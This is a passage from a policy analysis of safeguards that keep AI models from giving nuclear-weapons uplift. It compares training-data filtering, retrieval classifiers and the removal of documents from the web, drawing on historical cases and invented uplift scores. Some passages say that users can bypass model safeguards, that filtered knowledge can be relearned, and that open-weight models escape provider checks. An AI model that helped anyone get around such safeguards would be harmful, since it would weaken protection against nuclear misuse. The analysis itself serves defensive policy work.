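The objection is harder to answer once the classifier is running. The NNSA checked its work on invented prompts, partly to keep real conversations private. When the classifier flagged real conversations during the Middle East crisis, Anthropic judged them harmless. Conversations about the news were probably easy to judge, but a detailed question about an old laboratory report could be much harder. The people who can see the user's conversation may not know what makes it dangerous, and they may not be allowed to show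 it to the experts who do.

AI Now Institute also argues that users can bypass any safeguard built into or around a generative model. OpenAI partly agrees. It expects some attacks to work across many requests on any such model, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. This is a reasonable aim when someone needs the model's help for months, since each new attempt gives the provider another chance to notice. It offers much less protection if one retrieved page contains everything the person wanted.

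## Taking nuclear documents off the public web

Training filters and retrieval checks both leave documents online. A government agency or an archive can instead take a document down, which would in principle keep it from every search-enabled model and from people using ordinary search engines. US officials have tried to withdraw or withhold nuclear information many times, often after copies had already spread.

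### The Progressive case

In 1979, *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, planned to print an article about the hydrogen bomb by the freelance writer Howard Morland. Morland said that everything in it came from unclassified sources. The government replied that the article contained Restricted Data.

Judge Robert Warren sided with the government. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, he accepted that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe press freedom, but feared that a mistake in its favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) summarises his first order, which barred the defendants from disclosing the restricted parts in print or any other way. The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb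 Case*.

The injunction bound only the defendants and people working for them. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator that the supposed secret was already in published sources. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway. Another newspaper printed a letter in which a private citizen disclosed the secret, and several more threatened to do the same. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November. Until then, the magazine's readers could not read the article. One of Judge Warren's opinions in the case was also classified, so the defendants could not read it.

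This was an attempt to stop publication, so it differs from removing a document that is already public. But it suggests that suppressing one text does little when others can reconstruct it from open sources, and that a public fight over it encourages them to try.

While the ban was in force, officials discovered that reviewers had accidentally released a very sensitive document during a hurried programme that declassified nearly 1.5 million documents. According to GAO's *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979), the document was available to the public at a Los Alamos library from July 1975 until May 1979. The government could withdraw it, but nobody had recorded how many people had read or copied it.

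### The Los Alamos reports

In 1997, Los Alamos National Laboratory began posting online thousands of unclassified reports covering fifty years of nuclear science and related subjects. It ended public access after the attacks of September 11, 2001, as agencies across the government removed material they feared could help terrorists.

In *Restrict Access to LANL Reports due to 911?* (2001), an anonymous post on a forum about simulating fluid flow, a user described failing to download some reports and asking the library why. The user quoted the library as replying that the NNSA had requested the change, and that the library couldn't release any Los Alamos reports to the general public for now. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the other accounts.

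Two independent researchers saved most of the collection of reports, nearly ten gigabytes, according to Secrecy News' *Lost and Found* (2004). Secrecy News is a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit that campaigned against excessive secrecy. Its author, Steven Aftergood, told the Associated Press (2002) that the removals made people either waste time tracking down a missing report or produce worse work without it.

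Some of the withdrawn reports had obvious public uses. One reviewed past accidents in which nuclear material had started an unintended chain reaction. Years earlier, technical reports on this kind of risk had helped a local group challenge the licence of a small reactor on a Los Angeles university campus. The reactor closed permanently in 1984. Another withdrawn report seems useless to terrorists. It collected scientists' memories of a 1950 conversation in which the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why no extraterrestrials had turned up.

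Researchers' access remained uncertain for years. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2004) announced that its unclassified reports were available again after a temporary hold. This may have been a separate hold, and it is unclear whether the general public could use the reports. In 2007, the laboratory closed its archives to historians and then reopened them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Los Alamos Blocks Researcher Access to Archives*.

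Aftergood had not opposed every removal. Wolf (2001), in *Secrecy Foe Joins U.S. Move to Scrub Data on Web*, reported that soon after the 2001 attacks FAS took down about 200 of its estimated half-million web pages, or only about one in 2,500. Terrorists could still go to a library, but Aftergood did not think this justified making the information easy to get. "Let them work for it," he told Jesdanun (2001), in *Web Sites Pull Intelligence Data*. Probably the best argument for withdrawing a document that people have already copied is that removal can still delay a person who doesn't know where the copies are.

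### The captured Iraqi archive

In March 2006, the Bush administration opened a website for documents that US forces had captured in Iraq. Republicans in Congress had pressed for it, arguing that the papers would help people understand the danger Saddam Hussein had posed. The archive drew on millions of pages, mostly in Arabic, some of which concerned Iraq's nuclear research before the 1991 Gulf War.

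Scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained that some papers were sensitive, and officials quickly removed two of them, according to *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site* (Broad, 2006). Two weeks later, the New York Times reported experts' concerns about the nuclear papers, and the office of the director of national intelligence suspended the whole site for a review to make sure its content was "appropriate for public viewing", as quoted in Fox News' *Iraq Document Web Site Shut After Report of Access to Nuke*.

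Broad estimated that about a dozen documents were worrying. Closing the whole archive was the fastest way to deal with them, particularly since it was unclear how many others might be dangerous, as Lawrence Journal-World's *Access to Saddam-era documents cut* (2006) noted. But anyone studying Iraq under Saddam also lost access to the rest of the archive.

It is also unclear whether copies of the dozen survived. The site had been open for about eight months, but the most worrying papers had been up for only a few weeks, which gave people less time to find and save them.

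The experts worried mainly that some of the documents went beyond what was easily available online, according to KPBS's *U.S. Site Suspended for Posting Nuclear Documents* (2006). Secrecy News' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* was sceptical, because journalists had reported many times before that the secret of the bomb was out, and the basics had been public for decades. Both views could be partly right. The Livermore physicists had produced a paper design from open sources in the 1960s, but the records of a real weapons programme may contain practical details that the open literature leaves out.

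### A list that officials could not recall

In May 2009, the Government Printing Office mistakenly posted a 266-page draft of a list the government was preparing for international inspectors, covering American civilian nuclear sites and activities. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noticed the draft and republished it on June 1. The printing office took its copy down after newspapers reported the mistake, but by then people around the world had downloaded tens of thousands of copies, according to Secrecy News' *GAO*.

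The office also tried to recall the printed version. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009) reports that about 670 of the 900 or so printed copies were in a safe by December. But the office had shipped only about 240, so most of those in the safe had probably never left the building. Several websites still had the document in October. A State Department official asked FAS to remove its copy as a favour, admitting that it would make no practical difference, and FAS agreed.

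Officials told GAO that the release did not seem to have damaged national security, since most of the information was already public. They still considered the document sensitive because it gathered that information in one place. Secrecy News objected that a document whose release does no harm isn't meaningfully sensitive. That goes a little too far, because the agencies never formally assessed the damage and harm could take longer than a few months to appear. But the episode is decent evidence that an alarming nuclear document can be fairly harmless.

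### The plutonium ageing study

In 2026 there was a dispute over a summary of a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. Officials had marked the summary as unclassified from the start. The study was about maintaining the existing stockpile, and specifically how the plutonium in American weapons changes with age. It had large budget implications because the NNSA has cited ageing as a reason to make new plutonium cores, known as pits.

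The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, requested the summary under the Freedom of Information Act. The NNSA sent it with the entire text blacked out. The group posted that version on July 15 and complained about it in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026). The NNSA, not the group, released the hidden text on August 7. The agency continued to withhold the full report, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026).

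According to the summary, the plutonium was ageing slowly, and the changes seen so far did not call the weapons' present performance into question. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) that this casts doubt on the urgency of making new pits. That seems fair, although JASON also recommended establishing the capability to make them in case ageing causes problems later.

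It is unclear why the NNSA hid the summary, but it released the text about three weeks after blacking it out, which suggests that security never required the redactions. The public comment period on the plan to expand pit production had already ended on July 16, according to SRS Watch's *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026), so the findings came too late for people who wanted to cite them in their comments. An agency that decides which nuclear documents the public may see can also have an interest in their contents.

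### RAND's three questions

After the 2001 attacks, US agencies also restricted maps and other geographic data. Two of them asked the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, how to decide what should stay public. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, proposed three questions:

1. Is the information useful to an attacker?
2. Is it unique, or could the attacker easily get it elsewhere?
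3. What would restricting it add to security, and what would it cost the public?

Officials are supposed to ask these questions in order, so they need to weigh costs and benefits only for information that is both useful and hard to replace. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took its online library down for review in 2004, it adopted a much simpler rule, which was to remove anything terrorists could use, according to Nextgov's *National security concerns at issue* (2004). That rule covers only the first question and would remove much of almost any technical library.

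Baker and colleagues applied the first two questions to 629 federal datasets, chosen from a search of more than 5,000 websites because they seemed most likely to describe sensitive places. Fewer than 6% (at most 37) looked useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1% (at most six) were both useful and unique, and the researchers found none that were essential to an attacker. Because the sample was chosen for sensitivity, the percentages would probably be lower for federal data as a whole. But agencies had already removed some data after the attacks, which may have made the remainder look safer.

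These figures are weak evidence of how many nuclear documents would pass the same test, because a useful nuclear document is more likely to be unique than a useful map. An attacker who can't find a plan of one building can visit it or choose a different target, but a weapon designer can't inspect a weapon and is less able to change the problem to fit the available information.

RAND's questions still help separate the historical cases. Morland's article failed the uniqueness test if, as the Argonne physicists argued, its secret was already in print. Many of the Los Alamos reports would have failed the usefulness test, as would the plutonium summary, whose removal also meant a large loss to the public. The case for removal was strongest for the dozen Iraqi papers, provided the experts were right about them and officials left the rest of the archive open.

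A report that exists in one place on the day an archive posts it may exist in a hundred a month later, so the uniqueness test is a reason to review documents carefully before publication and to remove within days anything the review missed. Reviewing old releases is much less efficient. Secrecy News reported that when the Department of Energy checked 1.2 million pages of declassified files, it found 574 pages, or about one in 2,100, with information that should have stayed secret. The most common subjects were where the US had stored its weapons and how many it had. An AI classifier could make such reviews cheaper, though people with clearances would still have to check what it flagged.

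### What search-enabled models change

None of these withdrawals involved an AI model, so we can only infer what they imply for search-enabled models. The most direct implication is that "let them work for it" becomes a weaker argument when a model can do the work. A person looking for a missing Los Alamos report in 2002 had to find out who had saved a copy. A model can try dozens of queries, follow references from other papers, and recognise the same report under a different file name. That would help a historian as much as a weapon designer, so removal might now hinder honest readers less but also provide less protection.

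Models could also weaken the case for withdrawing compilations. Officials worried about the 2009 list because it brought scattered facts together, and a model that can search the web might assemble something similar from the original pages. RAND deliberately left out sensitive information that someone might create by combining sources. Reviewers who consider each document separately could approve twenty that are harmless individually but more useful together.

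Withdrawing a document from the web also doesn't remove copies that developers have already collected. If a crawler copied a report before the archive removed it, the report may still be in the pretraining corpus, and existing models keep whatever they learned from it. The developer would have to filter the stored copy before training new models.

Removing a page from a search engine's index, the database it draws results from, may matter more than it used to. A model relies heavily on the results its search tool returns, while people also learn about reports from footnotes, colleagues and librarians. If several AI products use the same index, one removal would affect all of them, unlike a block in one provider's tool. An archive could also keep a report on its own site and ask search engines not to list it, which would reduce public access less than deleting it.

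Researchers who use search engines would still have a harder time finding the report, and a model could reach it through a link on another page. Someone running an open-weight model could also use a different search engine.

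## How much nuclear uplift is left for either safeguard to remove

Filtering a document out of training data, blocking it during a search and taking it off the web all make some harmless knowledge harder to get. Whether any of these is worth doing depends on how much a model adds to what a person could already do with the public nuclear literature.

For data filtering, the quantity that matters is a difference between two scores. One group of people does a harmless stand-in for a nuclear task with an unfiltered, search-enabled model. A similar group does it with a filtered model that is otherwise identical and has the same search tool. Then

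effect of the filter = score with unfiltered model − score with filtered model

A third group should do the task with only a search engine. Subtracting its score from the other two groups' scores gives each model's uplift, which shows whether the filter removed most of the uplift or only a little.

### An example with invented scores

Suppose the groups score as follows. All of these numbers are invented.

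| What people use | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Search engine alone | 40 |
| Unfiltered model without search | 60 |
| Filtered model without search | 35 |
| Unfiltered model with search | 70 |
| Filtered model with search | 66 |

The filter removes 25 points when the models are offline but only 4 when they can search, because the filtered model can look up most of what it never learned. With search, the unfiltered model gives people 30 points more than a search engine does, so the filter removes 4 of those 30 points, or about 13% of the uplift. A developer who tested only the offline models would greatly overestimate the filter's effect.

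The 25-point figure overstates the filter's effect even for a model that has no search tool. People with the filtered offline model score 35, but they could score 40 with a search engine, so they would presumably switch, and the filter would then lower their score by 20 points. If they use both, and paste what they find into the model, the drop could shrink to around 4 points.

The search engine also sets a floor. No safeguard on a model can push people below 40 while the documents stay public, because they can always stop using the model. (People who trust a model's mistakes could do worse than that. Expert testers told Anthropic that its Claude Opus 4.6 presented plausible and implausible biology ideas with similar confidence. But a developer shouldn't count on its model being misleading.)

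The floor may be higher than 40 if people can use other models. If an unfiltered open-weight model with search would get them to 65, a commercial developer's filter can't push them below 65. The right baseline therefore depends on the question. Anthropic measures success in its CBRN tests against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, which is a good way to track how much AI has changed the overall risk. A developer deciding whether to filter its next model needs to know what people could do today without that model.

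The same invented scores can show what a retrieval-level safeguard would add. Suppose a provider could keep every nuclear document out of the model's context, including pasted ones, but did not check the answers. If people use the best single tool they have left, the results are:

| Safeguard | Best score available | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 |
| Filter only | 66 | 4 |
| Perfect block on documents only | 60 | 10 |
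| Both | 40 | 30 |

The two safeguards remove 30 points together but only 4 and 10 separately, because a model with only the filter can still read the documents online, and a model with only the block can still recall them from training. The 40 in the bottom row is slightly too low, since people could read a document themselves and ask the model about the general physics behind it. A perfect check on the model's answers would also bring the figure down to about 40 without any filter, but real classifiers miss some harmful answers.

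### Doing the search yourself

O'Brien and colleagues point out that people can search for themselves. In the example, they are suggesting that the score with a search engine alone is close to the score with a filtered model and search.

If that is right, filtering looks more effective but less necessary. If the search-engine score were 65 instead of 40 and the other scores stayed the same, the unfiltered model would give only 5 points of uplift. The filter would remove 4 of them, or 80% instead of 13%. With so little uplift to remove, a developer might reasonably decide not to filter.

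The open-book test makes this problem worse for filtering, because it suggested that filtered and unfiltered models do about equally well once they have the right text. If that is true, and people with the text also do about as well as a filtered model, then an unfiltered model would add little for anyone who could find the text. The filter would then have almost no uplift from public documents to remove.

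The argument is probably right about looking up a single fact and wrong about longer projects. In a trial of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic split twenty molecular biologists with PhDs into two groups and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on new biological workflows. One group had the model with web search, and the other had only the internet. The group with the model scored about twice as high, although the graders did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

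Both groups could search for themselves, so the search tool alone is unlikely to explain the gap. This is decent evidence against the idea that people with a search engine can do whatever a search-enabled model does for them. It is weaker evidence about nuclear work, because the trial was small and the task rewarded new ideas in biology. The trial also can't show how much of the gain a filter would have removed, because the model could draw on knowledge from training, online sources and its general reasoning ability.

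### Nuclear material as the main obstacle

A better reason to expect little nuclear uplift is that a lack of information isn't what stops most people from building a nuclear weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), the "principal bottleneck" is access to high-quality nuclear material. The Forum based the update on workshops with AI and nuclear security experts.

Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, reported on the same workshops, which the Forum paid for. They think a non-state group probably couldn't build a modern nuclear weapon but might manage a crude device using information that is already public. If so, the public literature already gives such a group most of the help it can, and the remaining safeguard is to keep the group away from nuclear material. States mostly store this material in highly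 secured facilities with armed guards.

OpenAI similarly says in its account of deep research that fissile material and the plants that produce it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide. It concentrates its CBRN work on biological and chemical threats because they have the lowest barriers to entry.

Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining enough material. If it succeeds, it has a 40% chance of completing a workable design with a search engine, or 70% with a model. Leaving out every other obstacle, its overall chances are

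with a search engine: 0.001 × 0.40 = 0.04%

with a model: 0.001 × 0.70 = 0.07%

The model raises the group's chance of success by three-quarters, but only from 0.04% to 0.07%. That increase could still be worth preventing, given the harm a nuclear explosion would do. Halving the chance of theft would cut the overall chance to 0.035%, which more than cancels the model's effect. A filter that lowered the design figure from 70% to 66% would cut the overall chance only to 0.066%. With numbers like these, spending money on guards and locks would do much more good than spending it on filters.

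The argument is less convincing for a government that already has nuclear material or the means to make it, like the country the Livermore physicists imagined. For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) surveyed and interviewed specialists on weapons of mass destruction. Between 20 and 42 people answered each nuclear question. The paper concludes that AI could help less experienced states sort through technical data for design knowledge, but would be of limited use to advanced nuclear states, which have already optimised their designs.

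A state with enough money could also train its own model on its own data, which a commercial developer's safeguards wouldn't affect. The safeguards would therefore matter most for the fairly small set of users who have some prospect of getting fissile material, lack experienced weapon designers, and depend on a model that someone else trained.

AI developers have an obvious interest in concluding that nuclear facilities need more attention than AI models do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests it may be more appropriate to focus on testing and strengthening the facilities' security. But Bajema and Zarka, in a study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, also describe acquiring and processing fissile material as the fundamental challenge. The agreement isn't fully independent, because the same Vienna research centre published both their report and Case Lackner and Kara's. Still, the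 view is common among people with no stake in AI, and it predates language models by decades.

None of these sources measured how much a model helps. The Frontier Model Forum set weapon design aside because progress on it would require classified information, and looked instead at the security of facilities and material. Its update is good evidence of what experts consider the main obstacle, but poor evidence of how much a model would help someone who had got past it.

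### What a model adds to scattered documents

One argument for larger uplift is that a search-enabled model can help users choose, compare and understand documents, which a search engine leaves them to do themselves. It can also translate. The captured Iraqi papers were mostly in Arabic, so many people who found the archive in 2006 would have needed a translator to read it, whereas the language would hardly slow them down with a current model.

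The Frontier Model Forum says AI could accelerate existing threats because it can quickly gather, process and combine large amounts of scattered public data. Bajema and Zarka write that the basic science of nuclear weapons is well documented in open literature that people can easily mine with AI, but that information specific to weapon design is harder to get. If they are right, a model helps most with the part of the subject that was already public.

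Their respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it helps people who already have expertise and resources more than it helps beginners. Many thought that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers. This seems right for a complete beginner, but less convincing for a good engineer who is new to one part of the problem and could ask basic questions about that part and still be able to use the answers. The Livermore physicists were in roughly that position.

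The need for practical skill is another reason to doubt that much uplift survives outside a test. Bajema and Zarka emphasise tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people can't fully write down and that filtering and searching barely affect. Even in biology, where there has been more research, it is uncertain how much the need for tacit knowledge limits the risk. Anthropic reports that the experts it surveyed generally considered tacit knowledge important, but some thought people overstate it as a barrier.

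### Uplift as time saved

If a model mainly helps people work faster, a score at the end of a fixed period captures only part of its effect. Suppose people with a model reach 70 points in a month, while people with a search engine reach 40 in a month and 70 after a year and a half. A one-month test would find 30 points of uplift, and a test with no deadline would find none. Both results would be correct, but neither would show that the model saved people seventeen months.

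Saving time matters more to a secret programme than it did to the Livermore physicists, who took about a year and a half to reach their first complete design and had nobody looking for them. A secret programme runs some risk of discovery every month, so a faster one is more likely to finish. Bajema and Zarka note that AI could shorten research for capable states and so potentially reduce their risk of detection.

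A filtered model might need thirty searches to reach an answer that an unfiltered model reaches in three. That could delay the user by only a few minutes, which is hardly a safeguard. The extra searches would matter more if they gave the provider's classifiers more chances to detect the project.

Different time limits can blur a comparison between models, as another of Anthropic's biology trials shows. In that trial, PhD-level experts were asked to write a protocol for a difficult virology task. Groups with Claude Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 0.52, while groups in an earlier trial with the older Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 0.61. The newer model was probably not worse at biology, and Anthropic says the different trial conditions may explain some of the differences. If one extra day can matter that much, a comparison of filtered and unfiltered models has to give everyone the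 same amount of time, and preferably record scores at several points.

### Help with getting the material

The bottleneck argument also depends on models being unable to help with the bottleneck, and the experts at the Forum's workshops were less sure of that. Case Lackner and Kara report that the experts' main concern was that models could draw useful conclusions from public information about civilian nuclear facilities, which is too plentiful and too technical for most people to understand without help. They expected models to help mainly with planning, and thought an attacker would still probably need physical access to the best-protected sites.

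Some of the experts pointed out that sifting large amounts of data isn't unique to the newest AI models, so it is uncertain how much uplift those models add. Even so, help with sifting data could be more useful to an attacker than help with weapon physics, because it bears on obtaining material, the step that stops most groups. In the invented example, raising the chance of obtaining material from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would double the overall risk, whereas the model's help with design raised it by only 75%.

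A filter aimed at nuclear weapons literature would remove little of the public information about a power station, because most of it is not about weapons. A developer could write a broader filter, but it would also remove material that local residents, journalists and engineers use. Filtering would probably work less well here than on old laboratory reports, because information about a working facility goes out of date and a model would often do better to search for the current version.

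The Frontier Model Forum mentions removing information from models, adding classifiers, and limiting what facilities make public, without choosing between them. It calls data filtering promising but says how well it reduces risk is still an open research question. It adds that openness about civilian nuclear operations may have posed less risk when people often had to request records and piece them together by hand.

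Some proliferation experts expect AI's help to extend further over time. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in June, drew on an April conference of more than 100 experts in Asilomar, California. It cites a warning that AI may eventually help countries or groups overcome bottlenecks to building a bomb. The warning comes from Allison and Herzog's paper on modelled scenarios, so the article is better read as a restatement than as new evidence.

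### Published nuclear tests

OpenAI published two sets of nuclear results for deep research in February 2025. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote the questions for both. The questions aren't available online, so the model could look up relevant background but not the answers.

The larger set has 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, with an emphasis on topics relevant to preventing proliferation. Deep research with browsing scored 3 percentage points higher than o1, an earlier OpenAI model, and every model tested except GPT-4o scored about the same. That gap is about seven questions, which could easily be chance. Deep research was also a newer model than o1, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of browsing. If deep research would have at least matched o1 without browsing, then browsing added no more than about 3 points.

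This is only weak evidence that search provides very little nuclear uplift, because the questions were a poor test of it. Much of nuclear engineering is in ordinary textbooks, which a sensible filter would leave in the training data, so the models may have been able to answer most of the questions without search. Search should help more with obscure facts scattered through old reports.

The smaller set has 87 multiple-choice questions that require expert or tacit knowledge, connections between fields, or calculations. Deep research with browsing scored highest, at 74%. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. Only two of the listed topics, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, are clearly about nuclear explosives. Most of the others are about radioactive sources or sabotage, so even a precise score would be fairly weak evidence of what a model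 knows about weapons.

The text of OpenAI's system card gives deep research's nuclear scores only with browsing. It doesn't compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data, or with people using a search engine. Readers therefore can't tell from the 74% how much of the model's performance came from search, how much the CBRN filter reduced it, or whether a person with the model would have done better than a person without it.

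OpenAI concluded that its deep research model could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. It added that it had used no classified information, which limited its ability to assess certain steps, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Department of Energy. The conclusion was reasonable for a model from early 2025, but it is weak evidence about current models, which can carry out much longer research projects.

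Anthropic, by contrast, ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own on Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. It left the testing to the NNSA, the agency that helped it build its nuclear classifier. Anthropic doesn't publish the results, and the agency gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance to protect sensitive information.

Testing by people who know the dangerous answers is probably the best available way to find out whether a model has dangerous knowledge, but it is much less useful for deciding what to filter. If the testers give only a general warning that a model is too helpful in some area, Anthropic may not be able to tell which documents the knowledge came from, or whether the model would have found them online anyway. Other developers and the public learn even less. The testers have the best evidence but can't share it, as with the yield of the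 Livermore physicists' design.

Herzog and colleagues see a version of this problem across nuclear and biological risks. AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but they need weapons experts to judge whether it is a concrete danger. Herzog and colleagues want a standing forum where the two groups would decide together which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. The forum could help choose what to test, but its members would still need something to measure.

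### The missing comparison

To settle most of this, researchers could run the same nuclear-proxy task with filtered and unfiltered models, each with and without search, and with a group of people using only a search engine. These five conditions are the rows of the invented table. O'Brien's team and Anthropic have trained matched pairs of filtered and unfiltered models, and Anthropic has compared people using a search-enabled model with people using only the internet. Combining the two designs would show how much of the uplift a filter removes.

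A developer could test the effect of removing literature from training data without using weapons material. It could choose an abandoned type of civilian reactor, remove the literature on it from one model's training data, and ask people to work out from old reports why the design failed. The reports would pose many of the same difficulties as nuclear weapons literature, including conflicting measurements, undefined symbols and several languages. Nobody would need a security clearance to write the questions or mark the answers. The Frontier Model Forum lists nuclear security tests that use no sensitive or classified information among its possible next steps, and a reactor task could be one way to design such tests for technical research.

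One difficulty is that the filter's effect may be small once the models can search, and small effects take a lot of people to detect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial would need about 4 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 30-point gap between an unfiltered model with search and a search engine, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 4-point effect of the filter would take about 225 people per group. A trial with ten people per group, about the size of Anthropic's biology trial, could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more, so finding no difference between the filtered and unfiltered models would not show that the filter had no effect.

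It would be cheaper to measure the filter's effect by having the models do the task alone hundreds of times, and to use people only for the comparison with a search engine. This would miss some of what people contribute, such as noticing an error or uploading a document the model failed to find. But a large developer could afford it, apart from the cost of training a capable model twice. The small models used in most filtering experiments would be too weak for the task.

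A model with search might do better on the reactor task than it would on a weapon, because the literature on an abandoned civilian reactor may be almost entirely public, whereas governments keep detailed weapon designs secret. The researchers could partly correct for this by replacing the live web with a fixed library that leaves out some of the most useful reports. They could then see whether the unfiltered model works around the gaps better than the filtered one, since knowledge of the wider literature should help most there.

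## Which safeguard suits which kind of deployment

A developer can filter nuclear documents out of the training data for any model it makes, but its control over the model's searches and answers depends on how it deploys the model. If it runs a chatbot on its own servers, it can check every page the model reads. Once it publishes the model's parameters, it can't check any of the pages read by copies that other people run.

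### Four deployments

The table compares two hosted models, which run on the provider's servers, with two open-weight models, which run wherever the user likes. We assume the provider of a hosted model also trained it, so the developer controls the training data in all four cases.

| Deployment | Who controls the search | Who controls the answers | Lasting safeguards the developer can enforce | What filtering adds |
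|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant with the provider's search tool | Provider | Provider | Filtering, refusals, checks at every step, account review | A backup when classifiers miss something |
| Hosted model with a customer's search tool | Customer | Provider, then customer | Filtering, refusals, checks on text entering and leaving the model, account review | The same backup |
| Open-weight model used offline | Nobody | User | Filtering | The most, until the user supplies documents |
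| Open-weight model with its user's own search | User | User | Filtering | Little for facts that are easy to find online |

For a hosted assistant, filtering is still a useful backup because a filtered model can reveal less when a classifier fails. In the invented uplift example, combining the filter with a perfect block on documents lowered people's scores three times as much as the block alone.

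Filtering may also make dangerous requests easier for classifiers to recognise, because a filtered model has to look up what it never learned. Rathi and Radford argue that even if very capable models could learn a filtered subject from a few retrieved documents, they would have to reason about it at length, which would give a classifier more text to check. This is plausible but untested, and it only helps if the provider can read the reasoning.

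The second kind of deployment is common in business. A company that makes research software for power stations might send questions to a hosted model along with passages from its own document store. The model's provider can't choose which sites or archives the software searches. But the model writes its queries and reads the results on the provider's servers, so the provider can still run classifiers on both.

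The provider mainly lacks knowledge of the people asking. The customer may know that a user is a licensed reactor operator, while the provider sees only a business account. False alarms also do more damage here, because a classifier that keeps withholding reactor reports could make the customer's product useless. The provider could relax its checks for that customer in return for a promise to screen users and keep records, but it would then depend on the customer to keep that promise.

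An open-weight release is much harder to take back than a hosted model. OpenAI acknowledged in its gpt-oss model card that it could not add safeguards or revoke access after release. Filtering training data lasts longer than refusal training, and it might significantly limit what a model can do on a laptop with no internet connection.

However, a developer that publishes a model's parameters can't restrict it to offline use. The user can connect a search tool at any time, or save a few hundred reports to a laptop and let the model search those. OpenAI built gpt-oss to work with tools such as web search. The developer should plan for the bottom row of the table, where filtering is the only lasting safeguard and helps least. If the developer thought that a model with search gave dangerous nuclear uplift, filtering alone would not make it safe to publish.

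Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of running them on their own computers. The company can add classifiers, and OpenAI expects some businesses to need extra safeguards of their own. These measures should help prevent casual misuse, but a determined user could choose a host without them.

### Costs and mistakes

Filtering takes little computing compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their corpus in about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and a developer only has to filter once, however many people use the model. A classifier adds some computing to every request for as long as the model is in service. But the two safeguards differ more in how easily a developer can correct mistakes.

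If a developer discovers after training that its filter missed a large archive of laboratory reports, it has to filter again and train a new model to remove the knowledge reliably, because suppression added to a finished model tends to wear off. Removing too much is easier to fix, because the developer can train the finished model on the missing text. Rathi and Radford conclude from their experiments that a developer could do this fairly efficiently, though they think it would still be expensive for an attacker.

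Developers have a reason to filter training data more aggressively before publishing a model's parameters than before hosting it. They can't recall published copies that contain too much nuclear weapons information, while engineers whose copy lacks information they need can give it their own documents. A provider that hosts its model can filter less aggressively and use classifiers to cover what the filter missed.

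A provider can quickly change the safeguards around a model it hosts, as Amazon did with Nova 2.0 Lite. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside study with nearly 800 participants. The study found that the model was below Amazon's risk threshold for nuclear weapons but meaningfully improved people's planning of radiological attacks. Amazon responded by strengthening its safety filters and monitoring related topics more closely, which did not require a new training run. If Amazon had published the model's parameters, these changes would have protected only the copies it hosted. The report gives no nuclear score and doesn't measure how much the new safeguards helped, so it adds only a little to the evidence on nuclear uplift.

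Filtering also leaves the developer with a sorted collection of the literature it was worried about. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to release the documents they had filtered out, as a precaution. A developer would have to protect a nuclear collection too. Deleting it would avoid this, but the developer could no longer check the filter's mistakes or restore what it had wrongly removed.

### Giving vetted users more

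Several research teams have suggested giving trusted users more capability than the public. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the filtered model to a restricted library for trusted users. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing the filtered model to the public and a fully capable version to trusted users. Shilov and colleagues point out that their method can produce both versions from one training run, because the developer can keep the reserved parameters for trusted users and delete them for everyone else. Maiwald and colleagues consider this ability to produce both versions an advantage over ordinary filtering.

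A restricted library is easier to change than a model, and the provider can record which documents each person uses. But the filtered model may lack the background it needs to combine those documents. A version trained on more of the literature should combine them better, particularly on long projects.

It is less clear whether the developer needs to plan the fuller version before training. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that teaching a model a subject after pretraining may work less well than including it from the start, which is a reason to prefer their method to retraining a filtered model.

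Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found little difference between the two approaches in their own experiments. They also extended the idea of removable parameters to several subjects at once. They gave an 800-million-parameter model separate small extra modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The nuclear text came from the US Department of Energy's research repository and from physics papers.

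When the model trained on nuclear text, the nuclear module always learned from it, while the rest of the model learned from it only about half the time. After training, the provider can switch each module on or off for each user. Four modules allow

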